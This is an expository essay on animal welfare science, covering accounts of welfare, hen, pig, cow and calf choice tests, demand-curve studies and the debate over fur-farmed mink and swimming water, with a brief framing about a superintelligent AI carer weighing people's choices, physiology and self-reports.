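# Judging the welfare of those in care by choice, physiology, behaviour and self-report

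## What welfare means and how it is studied without words

Welfare means how well a life is going for the one living it. The word covers bad lives as well as good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a person in the most terrible and permanent agony as having negative well-being. Animal welfare science tries to assess the welfare of animals, mostly those on farms and in laboratories and zoos, where people decide what the animals eat, how much room they have and which companions they live with.

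Animals cannot tell the people who look after them how they are. F. W. Rogers Brambell, who chaired a British government inquiry into factory farming in the 1960s, compared judging an animal's suffering with judging another person's. *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology* (Brambell, 1967) points out that nobody can measure another person's suffering either. People judge it by analogy with their own, using what the person tells them and the person's looks, behaviour and health. Because animals cannot describe their suffering, observers have to rely on their cries, expressions, reactions, behaviour, health and productivity. Brambell thought this made the judgement harder but not different in kind.

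Brambell rejected the view, held by some farmers, that an animal cannot be suffering if it keeps growing, laying eggs or giving milk. Active people often put on weight when they are confined and idle for a period, and they are unlikely to see the gain as a sign of contentment.

### Thorpe's buffalo

The Brambell Committee's *Report of the Technical Committee to Enquire into the Welfare of Animals* (1965) included an appendix by one of its members, the Cambridge animal behaviour scientist W. H. Thorpe. Most of the appendix concerned nerves, stress and instinct, but Thorpe also briefly raised the possibility of "asking" animals where they would rather live, and gave an example that had come about by chance.

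Early in 1964 a group of African buffalo were living in a part of Kenya that could no longer support them. People caught them, held them in pens much like cattle yards, and then released them in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall the buffalo came back towards human buildings and tried to get into the paddocks they had left. One tried to walk through the French windows of the office of the director of Kenya's national parks. Thorpe supposed that they preferred the pens to an unfamiliar park that smelled of lion and leopard. The buffalo could compare captivity with the wild because they had lived in both, whereas most farm animals have known only captivity.

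The story is weak evidence about buffalo. They were choosing between pens they had grown used to and a park they had never seen, so their choice could reflect either a liking for the pens or wariness of a strange place. The idea lasted, though. Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, trace the formal proposal to study animals' preferences for the sake of their welfare to this appendix. In 1973, Hughes and Black ran the first such experiment on a farm welfare dispute, letting hens choose between cage floors.

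### Three accounts of welfare

Knowing what an animal prefers tells us how well its life is going only if getting what one prefers is what makes a life go well, and people disagree about that. In *Philosophical Debate on the Nature of Well-Being*, Appleby and Sandøe (2002) match the main philosophical accounts of a good human life to ideas about animals.

Hedonists hold that welfare is how good or bad one feels, and that everything else matters only through its effect on feelings. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that welfare is getting what one wants. A third group holds that certain things make a life good whether or not the one living it enjoys or wants them. For animals, the usual candidate is healthy functioning, and some people add a natural life, in which a pig can root and a bird can fly.

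Robbins and colleagues (2018) note in *‘More than a feeling’* that hedonism has strong support among scientists who study animals. Ian Duncan, a leading defender, held that welfare is entirely a matter of feelings. Donald Broom defined welfare by how well an animal copes with its environment, which Sandøe (2010), in *Welfare*, classes as a version of the functioning account. Fewer people defend the view that animal welfare consists of satisfied wants, and Appleby and Sandøe suggest that preferences may matter chiefly because they help to reveal feelings.

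The accounts often agree. A starving animal feels bad, lacks what it wants and functions poorly. But they conflict in a case from *Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare* (Weary and Robbins, 2019), in which researchers have trained a chimpanzee to smoke. Suppose the chimpanzee enjoys the cigarettes and the damage to its lungs causes no symptoms. A hedonist has to say that smoking improves its welfare, at least until withdrawal or disease causes enough misery to outweigh the pleasure. Someone who equates welfare with healthy functioning says the chimpanzee is worse off from the start. Now suppose it comes to crave cigarettes it no longer enjoys. On the desire account, smoking still does it some good because each cigarette satisfies a want, but the hedonist no longer has a reason to approve.

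A farm animal can also function well but feel bad, or the reverse. *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) describes a calf that gets enough milk from a bucket but may still have a strong, frustrated urge to suck. It also describes a pig in polluted air whose lungs deteriorate without the pig appearing to notice or mind.

Which account of welfare people use can decide a practical dispute. Weary and Robbins describe two scientific reviews of stalls that confine pregnant sows. One review looked at growth, reproduction, injury and health, and concluded that the stalls could meet the animals' welfare requirements. The other looked at fear, frustration and the effects of having no control, and found serious problems even in the best stalls. More data of either kind would not have settled the disagreement, because the reviewers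 differed over what the data had to show.

Duncan offered several reasons for thinking that only feelings matter to welfare, but Weary and Robbins find none of them sufficient. He noted that even those who stress functioning agree that suffering matters, and that people know from introspection that feelings affect their own welfare. Both points support the claim that feelings matter, but not that nothing else does. His remaining reason was that nobody worries about the welfare of plants, which cannot feel. This confuses the question of who has welfare with the question of what welfare consists in. Even if only creatures that feel can fare well or badly, their welfare could still depend on more than their feelings.

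Ordinary judgements of welfare do not support hedonism either. Robbins and colleagues gave about 500 people one of four descriptions of a chimpanzee named Sally, who felt either very good or very bad and lived either in natural surroundings in good health or in a testing centre in bad health. Participants rated Sally's welfare higher when she lived naturally and felt bad than when she lived in the testing centre and felt good. However, in the story a drug kept Sally cheerful, and some participants may have doubted that it could, or valued happiness less when it came from a drug. Sally was also healthy only when she lived naturally, so the study cannot show whether participants cared about her health or her surroundings.

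### Dawkins's definition

Animal welfare research still has no commonly accepted definition of welfare after nearly 60 years, according to the review *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools*. Marian Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist who began testing the preferences of hens in the 1970s, has proposed a definition meant to be usable whatever people believe about animal minds. Under it, an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants. Dawkins (2017), in *Animal welfare with and without consciousness*, defines "wants" by behaviour that anyone can observe: the animal chooses a thing, comes back for more of it, or learns a task to get it.

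Both halves are necessary, and her reason comes from evolution. Animals move about, and natural selection has given them ways to act before they are harmed. They get hungry long before they starve and run before a predator has touched them. In captivity these urges can persist when they are no longer useful. A caged bird of a migratory species may have plenty of food, no predators and better prospects of survival than it would have in the wild, yet in the migration season it flutters against the bars for hours. It would pass a health check, so checking health alone is not enough. Giving animals what they want is not enough either, because animals, like people, sometimes choose what harms them in the long run.

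Dawkins deliberately leaves conscious feeling out of the definition. She once held that feelings were the key to welfare but now thinks this was a mistake. Scientists usually infer an animal's feelings by analogy, concluding that it is frightened because it acts as a frightened person does. But people can behave the same way with or without awareness. For example, they respond emotionally to a happy or angry face even when they are unaware of having seen it. A fleeing animal might therefore resemble a person who is afraid or one who reacts before feeling anything, and its behaviour alone does not show which. Brains also differ between species. In primates, one brain area identifies a taste and another registers how pleasant it is. Rodents have no such clear separation, so a rat and a person can learn the same thing about a food through quite different circuits.

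Dawkins does think that many species may well have feelings, possibly like human ones. But she argues that nobody yet knows how any brain produces experience, and that sick or frustrated animals should not have to wait for the answer. She also expects the definition to persuade people who doubt that animals are conscious, since they too have reasons to want healthy livestock and safe food. In her book *The Science of Animal Welfare*, she adds that scientists and non-scientists can understand the definition equally well.

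The definition leaves out feelings, yet many people care about the caged bird's fluttering because of what it is like for the bird. Weary and Robbins accept that researchers may measure health and preferences because feelings are hard to reach, provided they say so. They worry that welfare will come to mean whatever scientists are comfortable measuring. Health and preferences can also conflict, as they do in the smoking chimpanzee, and the definition includes no rule for weighing one against the other. It works better as a guide to what evidence to collect than as a theory of what makes a life go well.

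### The hidden state and its indicators

On all three accounts, part of welfare cannot be observed directly. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings, and its wants have to be inferred from what it does. Researchers instead observe indicators, such as a hormone level or a choice, which serve as evidence of a state they cannot see.

Some scientists concluded that feelings lie outside science, so they should study only bodily functioning. Others thought studying functioning would be enough, because feelings evolved to promote survival and reproduction and so should rise and fall with them. Fraser and colleagues accept the second argument for a badly nourished animal but not for a sow about to give birth in a bare pen. She becomes restless and destructive, probably because she has a strong urge to build a nest, even though a nest no longer serves its original purpose there. Her frustration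 need not affect her health or productivity.

Welfare researchers therefore draw on several kinds of indicator, which fall into four families:

- Choice. In a choice test, the researcher offers two or more options and records which one the animal takes or where it spends its time.
- Price paid. In a consumer-demand study, the animal has to work for a resource, for instance by pressing a plate with its nose, and the researcher records how its use of the resource changes as the work increases.
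- Physiology. The most familiar measures are of glucocorticoids, hormones that the body releases when it mobilises energy, including under stress. The chief one is cortisol in most mammals and corticosterone in birds and rodents.
- Rated demeanour. In qualitative behaviour assessment (QBA), observers score an animal's whole manner with words such as relaxed or anxious. Brambell hoped for something of this kind in 1967. Most people can tell a contented animal from a miserable one at a glance, he said, and he wanted to know whether posture and movement could make that impression more precise.

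An indicator that suits one account of welfare may reveal little under another. Sandøe observes that measures of functioning fit the view that welfare is doing well, but often indicate little directly about pleasure or suffering. Letting animals rank their options makes more sense if welfare depends on their own point of view. Dawkins uses what animals want to interpret the other measures. Glucocorticoids rise when an animal meets a predator and also when it expects food or sex, so a researcher needs to know whether the animal is trying to approach something or avoid it. Researchers also need to validate each indicator by showing that it measures the state it is meant to measure. Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, warns that researchers who want simple numbers may be tempted to overlook this.

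### A carer whose charges can talk

People can supply everything on that list and can also give self-reports, which are what they say about their own feelings, wants or life. A self-report of what someone wants is called a stated preference. A revealed preference is what an observer infers that someone wants from their choices, and it is the only kind of preference available from hens and buffalo. A tenant who says "I want to move to the coast" has stated a preference, but if the same tenant renews the lease in the city every year, an observer may infer a different one.

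The scenario here assumes that people are in the care of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than they are, which is responsible for their welfare and genuinely means well. It can see what people choose and what they will give up to get it. It can also measure their hormones, rate their demeanour, and ask them how they are and understand the answer. The scenario leaves aside whether anyone could build such an AI or should give it that role.

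The Brambell Committee held that people who keep a creature wholly and continuously under their control must accept total responsibility for it. Even with all this evidence, a carer in that position could find that someone says she is content but keeps trying to leave and has persistently high cortisol. The carer would then have to decide which evidence to believe.

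## Choice tests

Choice tests use an animal's behaviour to judge what it prefers. A hen cannot say whether she likes her cage, for example, but she can leave it when given a way into another. The hard part is knowing what the animal is responding to. A researcher may think a hen is comparing two floors when she is really comparing a dark corner with a bright one.

### How a choice test works

The researcher first picks the options, which should differ only in the feature under study. If the question is about floors, the cages should be the same size, equally bright and equally close to food.

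Choice tests usually use a T-maze or linked cages. A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a junction. The animal turns left or right, and each turn leads to a different option, where it stays for a fixed time before the next trial. With linked cages, the animal lives in the apparatus for hours, days or weeks and moves freely between the options. Fraser and Matthews (1997) describe a version for mice in which four test cages surround a central one and detectors in the passages record the animals' movements. By then, long recordings of this kind had largely replaced the brief T-maze trials of the 1970s.

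A T-maze test counts how often an animal chooses each option, and linked cages measure how long it spends with each. These measures can give different results. Dawkins (2023), in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, describes an experiment in which Charlton and colleagues gave dairy cows a choice between pasture and a barn with high-energy food. Twice a day, after milking, they took each cow to a spot 48 metres from both. The cows chose the pasture about 66 per cent of the time. Between milkings they could move freely from one to the other, and overall they spent more time indoors.

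Both results are right, since a cow may be keen to go out after milking and still do most of her eating indoors. Time is also a poor guide to the importance of brief activities such as drinking. Smid, Weary and von Keyserlingk (2020), in *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior*, note that researchers typically call an option "preferred" if animals choose it most often, consume the most of it or spend most of their time there. Charlton's cows preferred the pasture when judged by their choices, but the barn when judged by hours.

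Researchers also have to rule out other things that might attract the animal, such as the left side or the end nearer the door, so they swap the options around. The animal's choices are also weak evidence of preference until it has tried every option. *Preference testing of substrates by growing pigs* describes a three-week test with both safeguards. A feeder stood in the middle of a passage, 11 metres from the floor material at either end, so after every meal a pig had to decide which way to walk or whether to stay put. Growing pigs feed around 20 times a day, so each pig had up to 20 choices a day. The pigs spent the first week getting used to the pen. At the end of the second, the researchers switched the materials to see whether each pig would follow the material it had chosen or keep going to the same end.

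### Conditioned place preference

Some experiences do not fit this design because they happen only once. A calf loses its horn buds in a single procedure, so it cannot choose whether to repeat it. Researchers can instead use conditioned place preference to test how the animal remembers the experience.

The researcher starts with two places that look very different and records how long the animal spends in each. The animal then has the experience being tested in one place, and a different experience or none in the other. Finally, the researcher lets it move freely between the two, without repeating the experience. If the animal now spends more time than before where it had the experience, it probably liked the experience, and if it avoids that place, it probably disliked it.

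The method comes from drug research, but it also works for pain and milder annoyances. According to *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, rodents avoid a chamber in which they have had a painful injection, and the painkiller clonidine suppresses the avoidance. This suggests that the animals are avoiding the pain and not some other feature of the chamber. *Examining affective structure in chickens* reports that hens learned to avoid places where they had received a puff of air or a spray of water.

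An experiment with 16 dairy calves shows how easily the method can fail. Most British farmers give calves less than 6 litres of milk a day, although calves can drink more than twice that. In *Using the conditioned place preference paradigm to assess hunger in dairy calves*, Lafon, Mendl and Lecorps (2024) tested whether calves would prefer a place where they had felt full. Each calf drank 3 litres and up to 6 litres on alternate mornings, and after each meal spent four hours in a red pen or a blue one. Half the calves went to the blue pen after the larger meal, and half went to the red. After four days, each calf could roam between the pens for 30 minutes.

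Eleven of the 16 calves first entered the pen they had occupied after larger meals, but a split that uneven could well have arisen by chance. Meal size had no detectable effect on how long they stayed in each pen. They stayed longer in the blue pen, having also preferred blue before the training began. Balancing the colours stopped this preference from favouring either meal, but the preference could still have masked a small effect of the amount of milk.

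The result does not show that calves are indifferent to hunger, because these calves had drunk 3 litres shortly before the test and may not have been very hungry. Lafon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which broiler chickens preferred the place they associated with unlimited food, but only when they were hungry during the test.

### The first tests on hens

The Brambell Committee had criticised "chicken wire", a fine hexagonal netting, as a cage floor because it thought hens' feet were poorly adapted to grip it. It recommended a heavier rectangular mesh. Hughes and Black tested this in 1973 by keeping hens in cages with a different floor in each half and recording how long the birds spent on each side. Fraser and Matthews report that the hens had no strong preferences but overall leaned towards the fine netting.

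The experiment corrected a human guess about which floor hens prefer, but it did not show that chicken wire is a good floor, because hens may prefer one floor to a second and still like a third better. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981), hens preferred litter, a loose material they can scratch and bathe in, to wire. To reach the litter, they even entered cages so small that they could hardly turn around.

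In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) first gave hens free access to both a battery cage, the small wire cage then common on egg farms, and a much larger pen. Over 12 hours, the hens spent a considerable part of their time in the cage and showed no clear preference. She then used a T-maze in which one turn led to five minutes in a battery cage and the other to five minutes in an outdoor run. The hens tended to choose the run.

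The two experiments differed in the options offered as well as the apparatus, so they don't show that the T-maze was the more sensitive test. The first compared the cage with an indoor pen, and the second compared it with the outdoors. Dawkins suggested that the hens may not have seen enough difference between the cage and the pen. Both were indoors, and the pen differed mainly in being larger and having wood shavings on the floor.

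If hens spend equal time in two places, some may still prefer one of them. Fraser and Matthews cite Nicol's observation that hens with access to cages of several sizes always spent some time in the less popular ones. Preferences might differ between birds or change over time in the same bird, or the hens might just be checking their surroundings. Differences between birds are plausible, since Faure (1994), in *Choice tests for space in groups of laying hens*, found that some hens or groups may prefer a small cage.

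The hens' previous housing also affected their choices. Birds from battery cages tended at first to choose the cage over the run, but a few minutes outside were enough to overcome this preference. Birds that had been living outdoors consistently chose the run. If Dawkins had tested only caged hens and stopped after the first few trials, she might have reported that hens prefer battery cages.

### How the set-up changes the answer

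Whether pigs prefer straw to bare concrete depends on the circumstances. Fraser got very inconsistent results when testing this preference in 1985, and later experiments showed why. Pigs are strongly attracted to straw when foraging, but care little about it while using a feeder or drinker. When resting, they choose straw in a cool room and avoid it in a warm one. A sow's liking for straw rises sharply shortly before she gives birth, when she would normally build a nest.

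*The effect of bedding on the behaviour and welfare of pigs* lists three benefits of straw that Fraser identified: a more comfortable floor, something to play with and extra bulk in the diet. The bulk should matter more to a sow on restricted rations than to a young pig with unlimited food. An average preference for straw across all pigs, seasons and times of day would be a poor guide for any particular pig. A farmer choosing one kind of pen still has to know when straw matters to the animals.

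Cows' use of pasture varies in the same way. Across the experiments that Smid and colleagues reviewed, cows with a free choice spent from 8 to 72 per cent of their time on pasture. They went out more at night and less in rain or in hot, humid weather. The cows that spent only 8 per cent of their time there had grown up indoors, which may explain the low figure.

Two studies of how wide a stall sows want for farrowing (giving birth) produced opposite answers. Fraser and Matthews describe an experiment, which they credit to Baxter, in which four solid parallel walls in the middle of a large room formed three open-ended stalls, 550, 950 and 1,350 mm wide. The sows used the narrowest stall more often than the wider ones, and Baxter concluded that they prefer small farrowing sites. Petchey (1993), in *Nest site choice by farrowing sows offered cubicles or parallel walls*, reports on a trial with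 the same spacings, in which 44 per cent of the sows farrowed between the closest walls. According to Petchey (1991), in *Spatial Preferences of farrowing sows*, the three distances roughly matched the width, height and length of a sow's body, so the favourite stall was barely wider than the sow.

In *Sow preference for farrowing-crate width*, Phillips, Fraser and Thompson (1992) gave 12 sows a choice of three crates, 450, 750 and 1,200 mm wide, arranged like spokes around a central area. The sows preferred the widest crate before, during and after birth. It was the only one with enough room to turn around.

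Fraser and Matthews suggest two explanations. Baxter's stalls had solid walls, so a narrow stall hid the sow better than a wide one. Sows could also walk straight through Baxter's stalls, so width would matter much less to them than to sows in the other experiment, which had to back out of a crate if they could not turn around.

Other evidence supports the idea that sows were looking for cover. *Behavioural observations of peri-parturient sows and the development of alternative farrowing accommodation* (Arey, 1997) reports that 89 of 100 nests in outdoor enclosures had shelter on at least one side. Sows' preference for enclosed spaces also weakened when researchers used open bars instead of solid walls. In *Preference by sows for a partially enclosed farrowing crate* (Phillips, Fraser and Thompson, 1991), less experienced sows preferred crates with some enclosure at the sides, but this preference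 largely disappeared in sows that had repeatedly used open crates.

If this is right, Baxter's sows were choosing cover, and a wide stall with better cover might have suited them just as well. Researchers can reduce such confusion by repeating an experiment in a different apparatus or by varying one feature at a time. Fraser and Matthews describe tests in which pigs chose between loading ramps that differed in only one feature, such as slope or lighting. The pigs had clear preferences about slope and grip but seemed indifferent to the other features. Farmers can apply that finding to untested ramps.

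### Familiar floors

The caged hens got over their wariness of the outdoor run within minutes, but sows took much longer to accept an unfamiliar floor. Phillips, Fraser and Thompson (1996), in *Sow Preference for Types of Flooring in Farrowing Crates*, offered sows three crates, one with solid concrete, one with plastic-coated rods and one with galvanised steel rods. They divided each sow's food among the crates so that she had to visit all three every day. Because sows rest for about 85 per cent of the time, they recorded where each sow lay down.

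The first nine sows, which came from a room with a concrete floor, strongly preferred to lie on concrete in the days before and just after giving birth. By the second week after birth, the preference had weakened and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the sows still favoured concrete, however, and a test with so few animals could have missed a real preference.

The sows might have grown used to the other floors, or they might have wanted something different once their piglets were born. Phillips and colleagues therefore kept 18 more sows for a week before the test, six on each of the three floors. Of the six that had lived on metal, four used metal more than any other floor before giving birth. Of the six that had lived on concrete, five lay mostly on concrete. But those from the plastic-coated floor made little use of it, so familiarity alone does not explain the sows' choices.

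A stronger preference also overrode familiarity at farrowing. All six sows that had preferred metal beforehand moved to another floor during farrowing and the days just after it. Phillips and colleagues suggest that metal felt cold against the udder, which is warm and swollen at that time. A sow that avoids cold floors will also tend to choose a better place for newborn piglets.

The early preference for concrete may be more than habit. A sow may need practice before she can lie down and get up easily on metal rods, so an unfamiliar floor may be worse for her at first. The early result indicates fairly well where she would rather be that week, but it is a poor basis for choosing a floor that will be in place for years.

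### What a ranking leaves out

A well-run choice test shows how certain animals rank, at a particular time, only the options the researcher offers. In *The effect of straw on farrowing site choice and nest building behaviour*, Arey, Petchey and Fowler gave 16 sows a choice between a hollow, a mattress, a nest box and a plain flat area. None farrowed on the flat area, and the sows had no significant preference among the other three. The researchers then replaced the flat area with straw for a second group. According to Arey's review, every sow in that group farrowed on the straw when there was at least 4.5 kg of it. The first test had therefore left out an option that sows preferred to the hollow, the mattress and the nest box.

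*Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions* (Kirkden and Pajor, 2006) distinguishes whether an animal prefers one thing to another from whether it wants to obtain or avoid a thing at all. The study of crate widths shows why this matters. Before Phillips and colleagues offered the 1,200 mm crate, they tested widths of 450, 600 and 750 mm, all too narrow for a sow to turn around in. The sows preferred the 750 mm crate during and after farrowing. A manufacturer could have used this result to advertise the 750 mm crate as the one sows choose, although the next experiment showed that they preferred having room to turn.

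When sheep are shorn, every option may be bad. Some veterinarians had claimed that electro-immobilisation, which uses a pulsed electric current to keep a sheep still, made restraint less distressing. Rushen tested this by letting sheep run down a corridor several times. At the far end, a person held some, held others while applying the current, and left the rest alone. The sheep that received the current ran more and more slowly and eventually became reluctant to approach the end. Those that were only held ran faster, and those left alone ran fastest.

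Rushen compared the speeds of sheep that had received different treatments, so this was not strictly a choice test. Given a choice between the two kinds of restraint, sheep would presumably have chosen the person without the current, which would be useful to know for a shearer who has to use one method. But only the comparison with the uncaught sheep suggests that they also want to avoid being held.

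Linked cages can provide a similar check if the animal can stay out of all the options. In the flooring study, three of the nine sows in the first experiment rested mainly in the central area rather than in any crate during at least one period. Phillips and colleagues left those observations out of their analysis. That was reasonable for ranking floors, but the sows' behaviour may have been evidence about the crates.

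A ranking also does not measure how much the animal cares. Fraser and Matthews contrast preferring grapes to cherries with preferring a house to a dungeon. Choice tests are good at detecting both trivial and important preferences, because the same animal meets all the options at the same time and in nearly the same place, with little else varying. A trivial preference can therefore be statistically significant. As *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* points out, an animal that prefers something does not necessarily suffer without it. To learn how much a preference matters, researchers have to make the animal give something up for it.

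## Measuring how much an animal will pay

A hen that prefers litter to wire may want the litter badly or hardly care. In 1983, Marian Dawkins proposed two ways to measure how strongly an animal wants something. A researcher can compare the want with a well-understood one, such as hunger, or can make the animal work for a resource, raise the amount of work, and record how much of the resource it still takes. Dawkins borrowed the second method from economics.

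A simpler experiment can show that a preference is more than trivial. Fraser and Matthews describe how Dawkins and Beardsley tested whether hens would learn to peck a key or break a light beam to enter a cage with litter. A hen that learns to do this must care somewhat about litter, but the result does not show whether she cares more about it than about a perch or a nest.

### Weighing one want against another

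Researchers call comparing an animal's desire for something with its hunger "titration", after the method chemists use to find a solution's strength by adding a known solution until the reaction is complete. Dawkins trained hens to enter two cages from a single starting point, one with litter for dust-bathing but no food, and the other with food but no litter. The hens chose after zero, three or 12 hours without food. The results suggested that they wanted to dust-bathe about as much as they wanted to eat after three hours without food.

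Hours without food can then serve as a rough scale for how much an animal wants other things. *Operant animal welfare* (Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor, 2008) reviews experiments in which animals learn a task to get a resource. In one of them, hens worked as hard for a nest box as they did for food after 20 hours without eating. This suggests that a nest matters much more to hens than a dust bath, although the nest and dust-bath experiments used different methods.

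The scale is rough because both wants vary. A hen that has just dust-bathed may care less about litter than one that has gone days without it, so the three-hour figure applies only to hens in the conditions Dawkins tested.

Dawkins also limited the time hens had to eat and use litter. She put them in a pair of linked cages for two, four or eight hours a day, with food and water in one cage and only litter in the other. They had no food or litter the rest of the time. The hens spent a good deal of time on the litter when they had eight hours, but cut back on it in order to eat when they had only two. A hen that has to fit a day's meals into two hours would cut back on almost any other activity, so this result shows that eating comes first but is weak evidence of how much litter matters to a well-fed hen.

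### Demand curves

A demand curve shows how much of something a buyer takes at each price. For an animal, effort takes the place of money and can be measured in lever presses, distance walked or weight pushed.

Researchers usually summarise a demand curve by its price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount taken for each one per cent change in price. Suppose a pig presses a plate with its nose to earn portions of food in one test and short periods with another pig in a second test. At 10 presses per reward, it earns 40 rewards a day in each test. The researcher then doubles the price to 20 presses.

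| Reward | Rewards at 10 presses | Total presses | Rewards at 20 presses | Total presses | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 40 | 400 | 36 | 720 | about −0.15 |
| Company | 40 | 400 | 16 | 320 | about −1.3 |

For a price change this large, researchers calculate elasticity with logarithms, because dividing the plain percentages would give a different answer depending on whether the price went up or down. The elasticity for food is log(36/40) divided by log(20/10), or −0.15, and for company it is log(16/40) divided by log(20/10), or −1.3.

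The pig works almost twice as hard to keep up its food intake. When company requires more work, the pig seeks so much less of it that it ends up working less than before. An elasticity of −1 separates the two cases, at which doubling the work required for each reward halves the amount taken and leaves total work unchanged. Economists call demand inelastic when elasticity is between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is below −1. Dawkins suggested that inelastic demand indicates what matters most to an animal, as it indicates necessities for people, while elastic demand indicates luxuries.

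Fraser and Matthews summarise an experiment of this kind that Matthews and Ladewig (1994) ran with real pigs. As the number of presses required for food rose from one to 30, the pigs pressed more and kept their intake fairly constant. When the reward was contact with another pig, they did not press enough to make up for the increase, so they got less contact.

According to Patterson-Kane and colleagues, each reward in Matthews and Ladewig's study of pigs was a brief contact through a small opening. They think that studies with hard barriers between the animals probably underestimate how much animals want company. Calves, for instance, work for contact with other calves, especially if they can touch with their whole bodies. A pig might work much harder to live in a group than for such brief contact, so the study doesn't show that company is a luxury for pigs.

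### Other measures of value

Researchers use other measures alongside elasticity because it can mislead on its own. For example, people buy about as much table salt when its price doubles, partly because salt costs so little that they hardly notice.

The reservation price is the most a subject will do or give to get a resource. Economists also estimate people's reservation prices, including for social media. Total expenditure is all the work an animal does for a resource over a given period. The two measures can rank resources differently. A hen lays at most about one egg a day, so she might push a very heavy door to reach a nest but still do less work for nests than for food over a week.

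Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what the buyer actually paid. Suppose an animal would make up to 30 presses for its first visit to a pool each day, 20 for a second and 10 for a third. If every visit requires 10 presses, it makes three visits for 30 presses in total, although it would have made up to 60. The surplus is 30 presses. On a graph, this is the area below the demand curve and above the line showing the presses required per visit. If visits require no presses, the surplus is the whole area under the curve.

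### Mink and the swimming pool

*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) is the best-known study of this kind and used all four measures. Wild American mink live along waterways and hunt on land and in water, but on fur farms they live in wire cages with a nest box, food and drinking water. Opponents of fur farming argued that this frustrated the animals, while defenders pointed to their good health and successful breeding. The study tried to settle the question by testing what mink would work to reach.

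The manuscript they deposited, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes the set-up. Eight male and eight female mink from farm stock each had an ordinary farm cage, with doors leading to seven compartments of similar size. One compartment gave access to a pool of water about 1.5 metres long, half a metre wide and 20 centimetres deep. The others contained:

- a raised platform at the top of a two-metre wire tunnel
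- new objects every day, such as packaging or a traffic cone
- a second nest site, made from a wire box of hay
- toys to chew and handle, such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing, to show how much the mink would pay just for extra space.

The researchers increased the weight on the entrance doors by 0.25 kg every seven days, from zero to 1.25 kg, so the experiment lasted six weeks. Equipment recorded the mink's visits around the clock.

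The pool came first on every measure. The mink put the most total effort into reaching it, pushed the heaviest weights to get there and had the greatest consumer surplus from it. Their demand for it was the least elastic. This agreement matters because each measure has different weaknesses. The mink came from stock bred in captivity for more than 70 generations, so any interest in water had persisted through a long period of farming.

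The researchers then denied 14 of the mink access to the pool, the second nest site, the empty compartment and their food, one at a time for 24 hours each, and measured cortisol in the animals' urine. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent on average when the mink had no food and by 34 per cent when they could not reach the pool. It did not rise when the researchers closed off the nest site or the empty compartment.

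The manuscript calls the response to losing the pool "indistinguishable" from the response to losing food, but its statistics for this comparison are inconsistent. It reports a t-value of 2.47 and a p-value above 0.05, which would mean the difference was not statistically significant. With 14 animals, however, a t-value of 2.47 gives a significant p-value of about 0.03, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Even if the reported p-value is right, a test on 14 animals could easily miss a real difference, so the experiment does not show that losing the pool was as stressful as losing food.

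The discrepancy does not affect the separate finding that the mink's cortisol rose above normal when they lost the pool. But cortisol also rises with activity, and the mink whose cortisol rose most also tended to become more active. The rise is consistent with frustration but does not prove it.

### Need or luxury

If mink need to swim, mink that cannot swim should show signs of harm. Other researchers looked for such signs and got mixed results. Vinke, Hansen and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *To swim or not to swim* (2008) and concluded that swimming is probably not an inborn need. Their co-author Jonathan Cooper had worked on the 2001 experiment.

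Many of the studies recorded stereotypies, which are repetitive movements with no apparent purpose, such as pacing. Animals often develop them in barren cages. In most of the studies, mink with a water bath performed about as many stereotypies as mink without one. Baths also made no difference to reproduction or immune responses in the studies that measured them.

Some mink had no interest in swimming. In one study, 14 of 40 animals with a bath never entered it. In another, 11 mink swam between zero and 177 times in 24 hours. Hansen and Jensen required mink to press a lever from five to 60 times for access to a running wheel or swimming water, and found that demand for both was equally elastic. If the demand curve for swimming shows that it is a need, running in a wheel would seem to be one too.

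The cortisol result was also hard to repeat. Korhonen and colleagues found that stress hormones rose after they blocked access to the water, peaked in the second week and then fell. When Warburton and Mason blocked access in a later study, the mink scrabbled to get in, but their stress hormones did not rise significantly. Vinke and colleagues add that mink like to drink from a bath, so those shut out might drink less, which can raise cortisol. They also suggest that a closed door might be stressful whatever lies behind it. In the 2001 experiment, cortisol did not rise when the researchers closed the doors to the nest site and the empty compartment, which is some evidence against this last suggestion, but the mink had valued those compartments less than the water.

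Vinke and colleagues suggest that the evidence conflicts because experience of water creates the desire for it. They borrow the idea from research on drug addiction, in which a substance produces a craving that the user did not have before. All the mink in the demand studies had been able to use a pool. If they are right, a mink that has never seen a pool would not miss it, and a farm without pools would not frustrate its animals in this way.

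Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris dispute this conclusion in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* (2017). Vinke and colleagues had used a strict definition, which counts a behaviour as a need only if every member of the species performs it, the urge comes mainly from inside the animal and builds up over time, and preventing it causes chronic stress. Kornum and colleagues argue that even some obvious needs do not fit this definition. For example, pigs that have eaten their fill start eating again when they see other pigs eat, so something outside the animal can trigger even feeding.

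They also question the evidence that some mink do not want to swim. Only eight of the 20 studies in the earlier review reported how many animals swam. All of the mink swam in three of these studies, at least 80 per cent did in four, and 65 per cent did in the other. Age and experience seem to matter. Mononen and colleagues gave baths to 18 young mink that had never encountered one, and all of them swam within ten days. Adults new to water took longer, and some never swam.

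Age could also explain why baths often failed to reduce stereotypies. Most of the studies used adults, whose habits may have been too fixed to change. But Mononen and colleagues found fewer stereotypies in mink with access to water, and Ahola and colleagues found fewer signs of stress in mink with baths than in mink that had never had one. The second result counts against the idea that mink lose nothing if they never encounter water, although the bath may have helped simply by making a dull cage more interesting.

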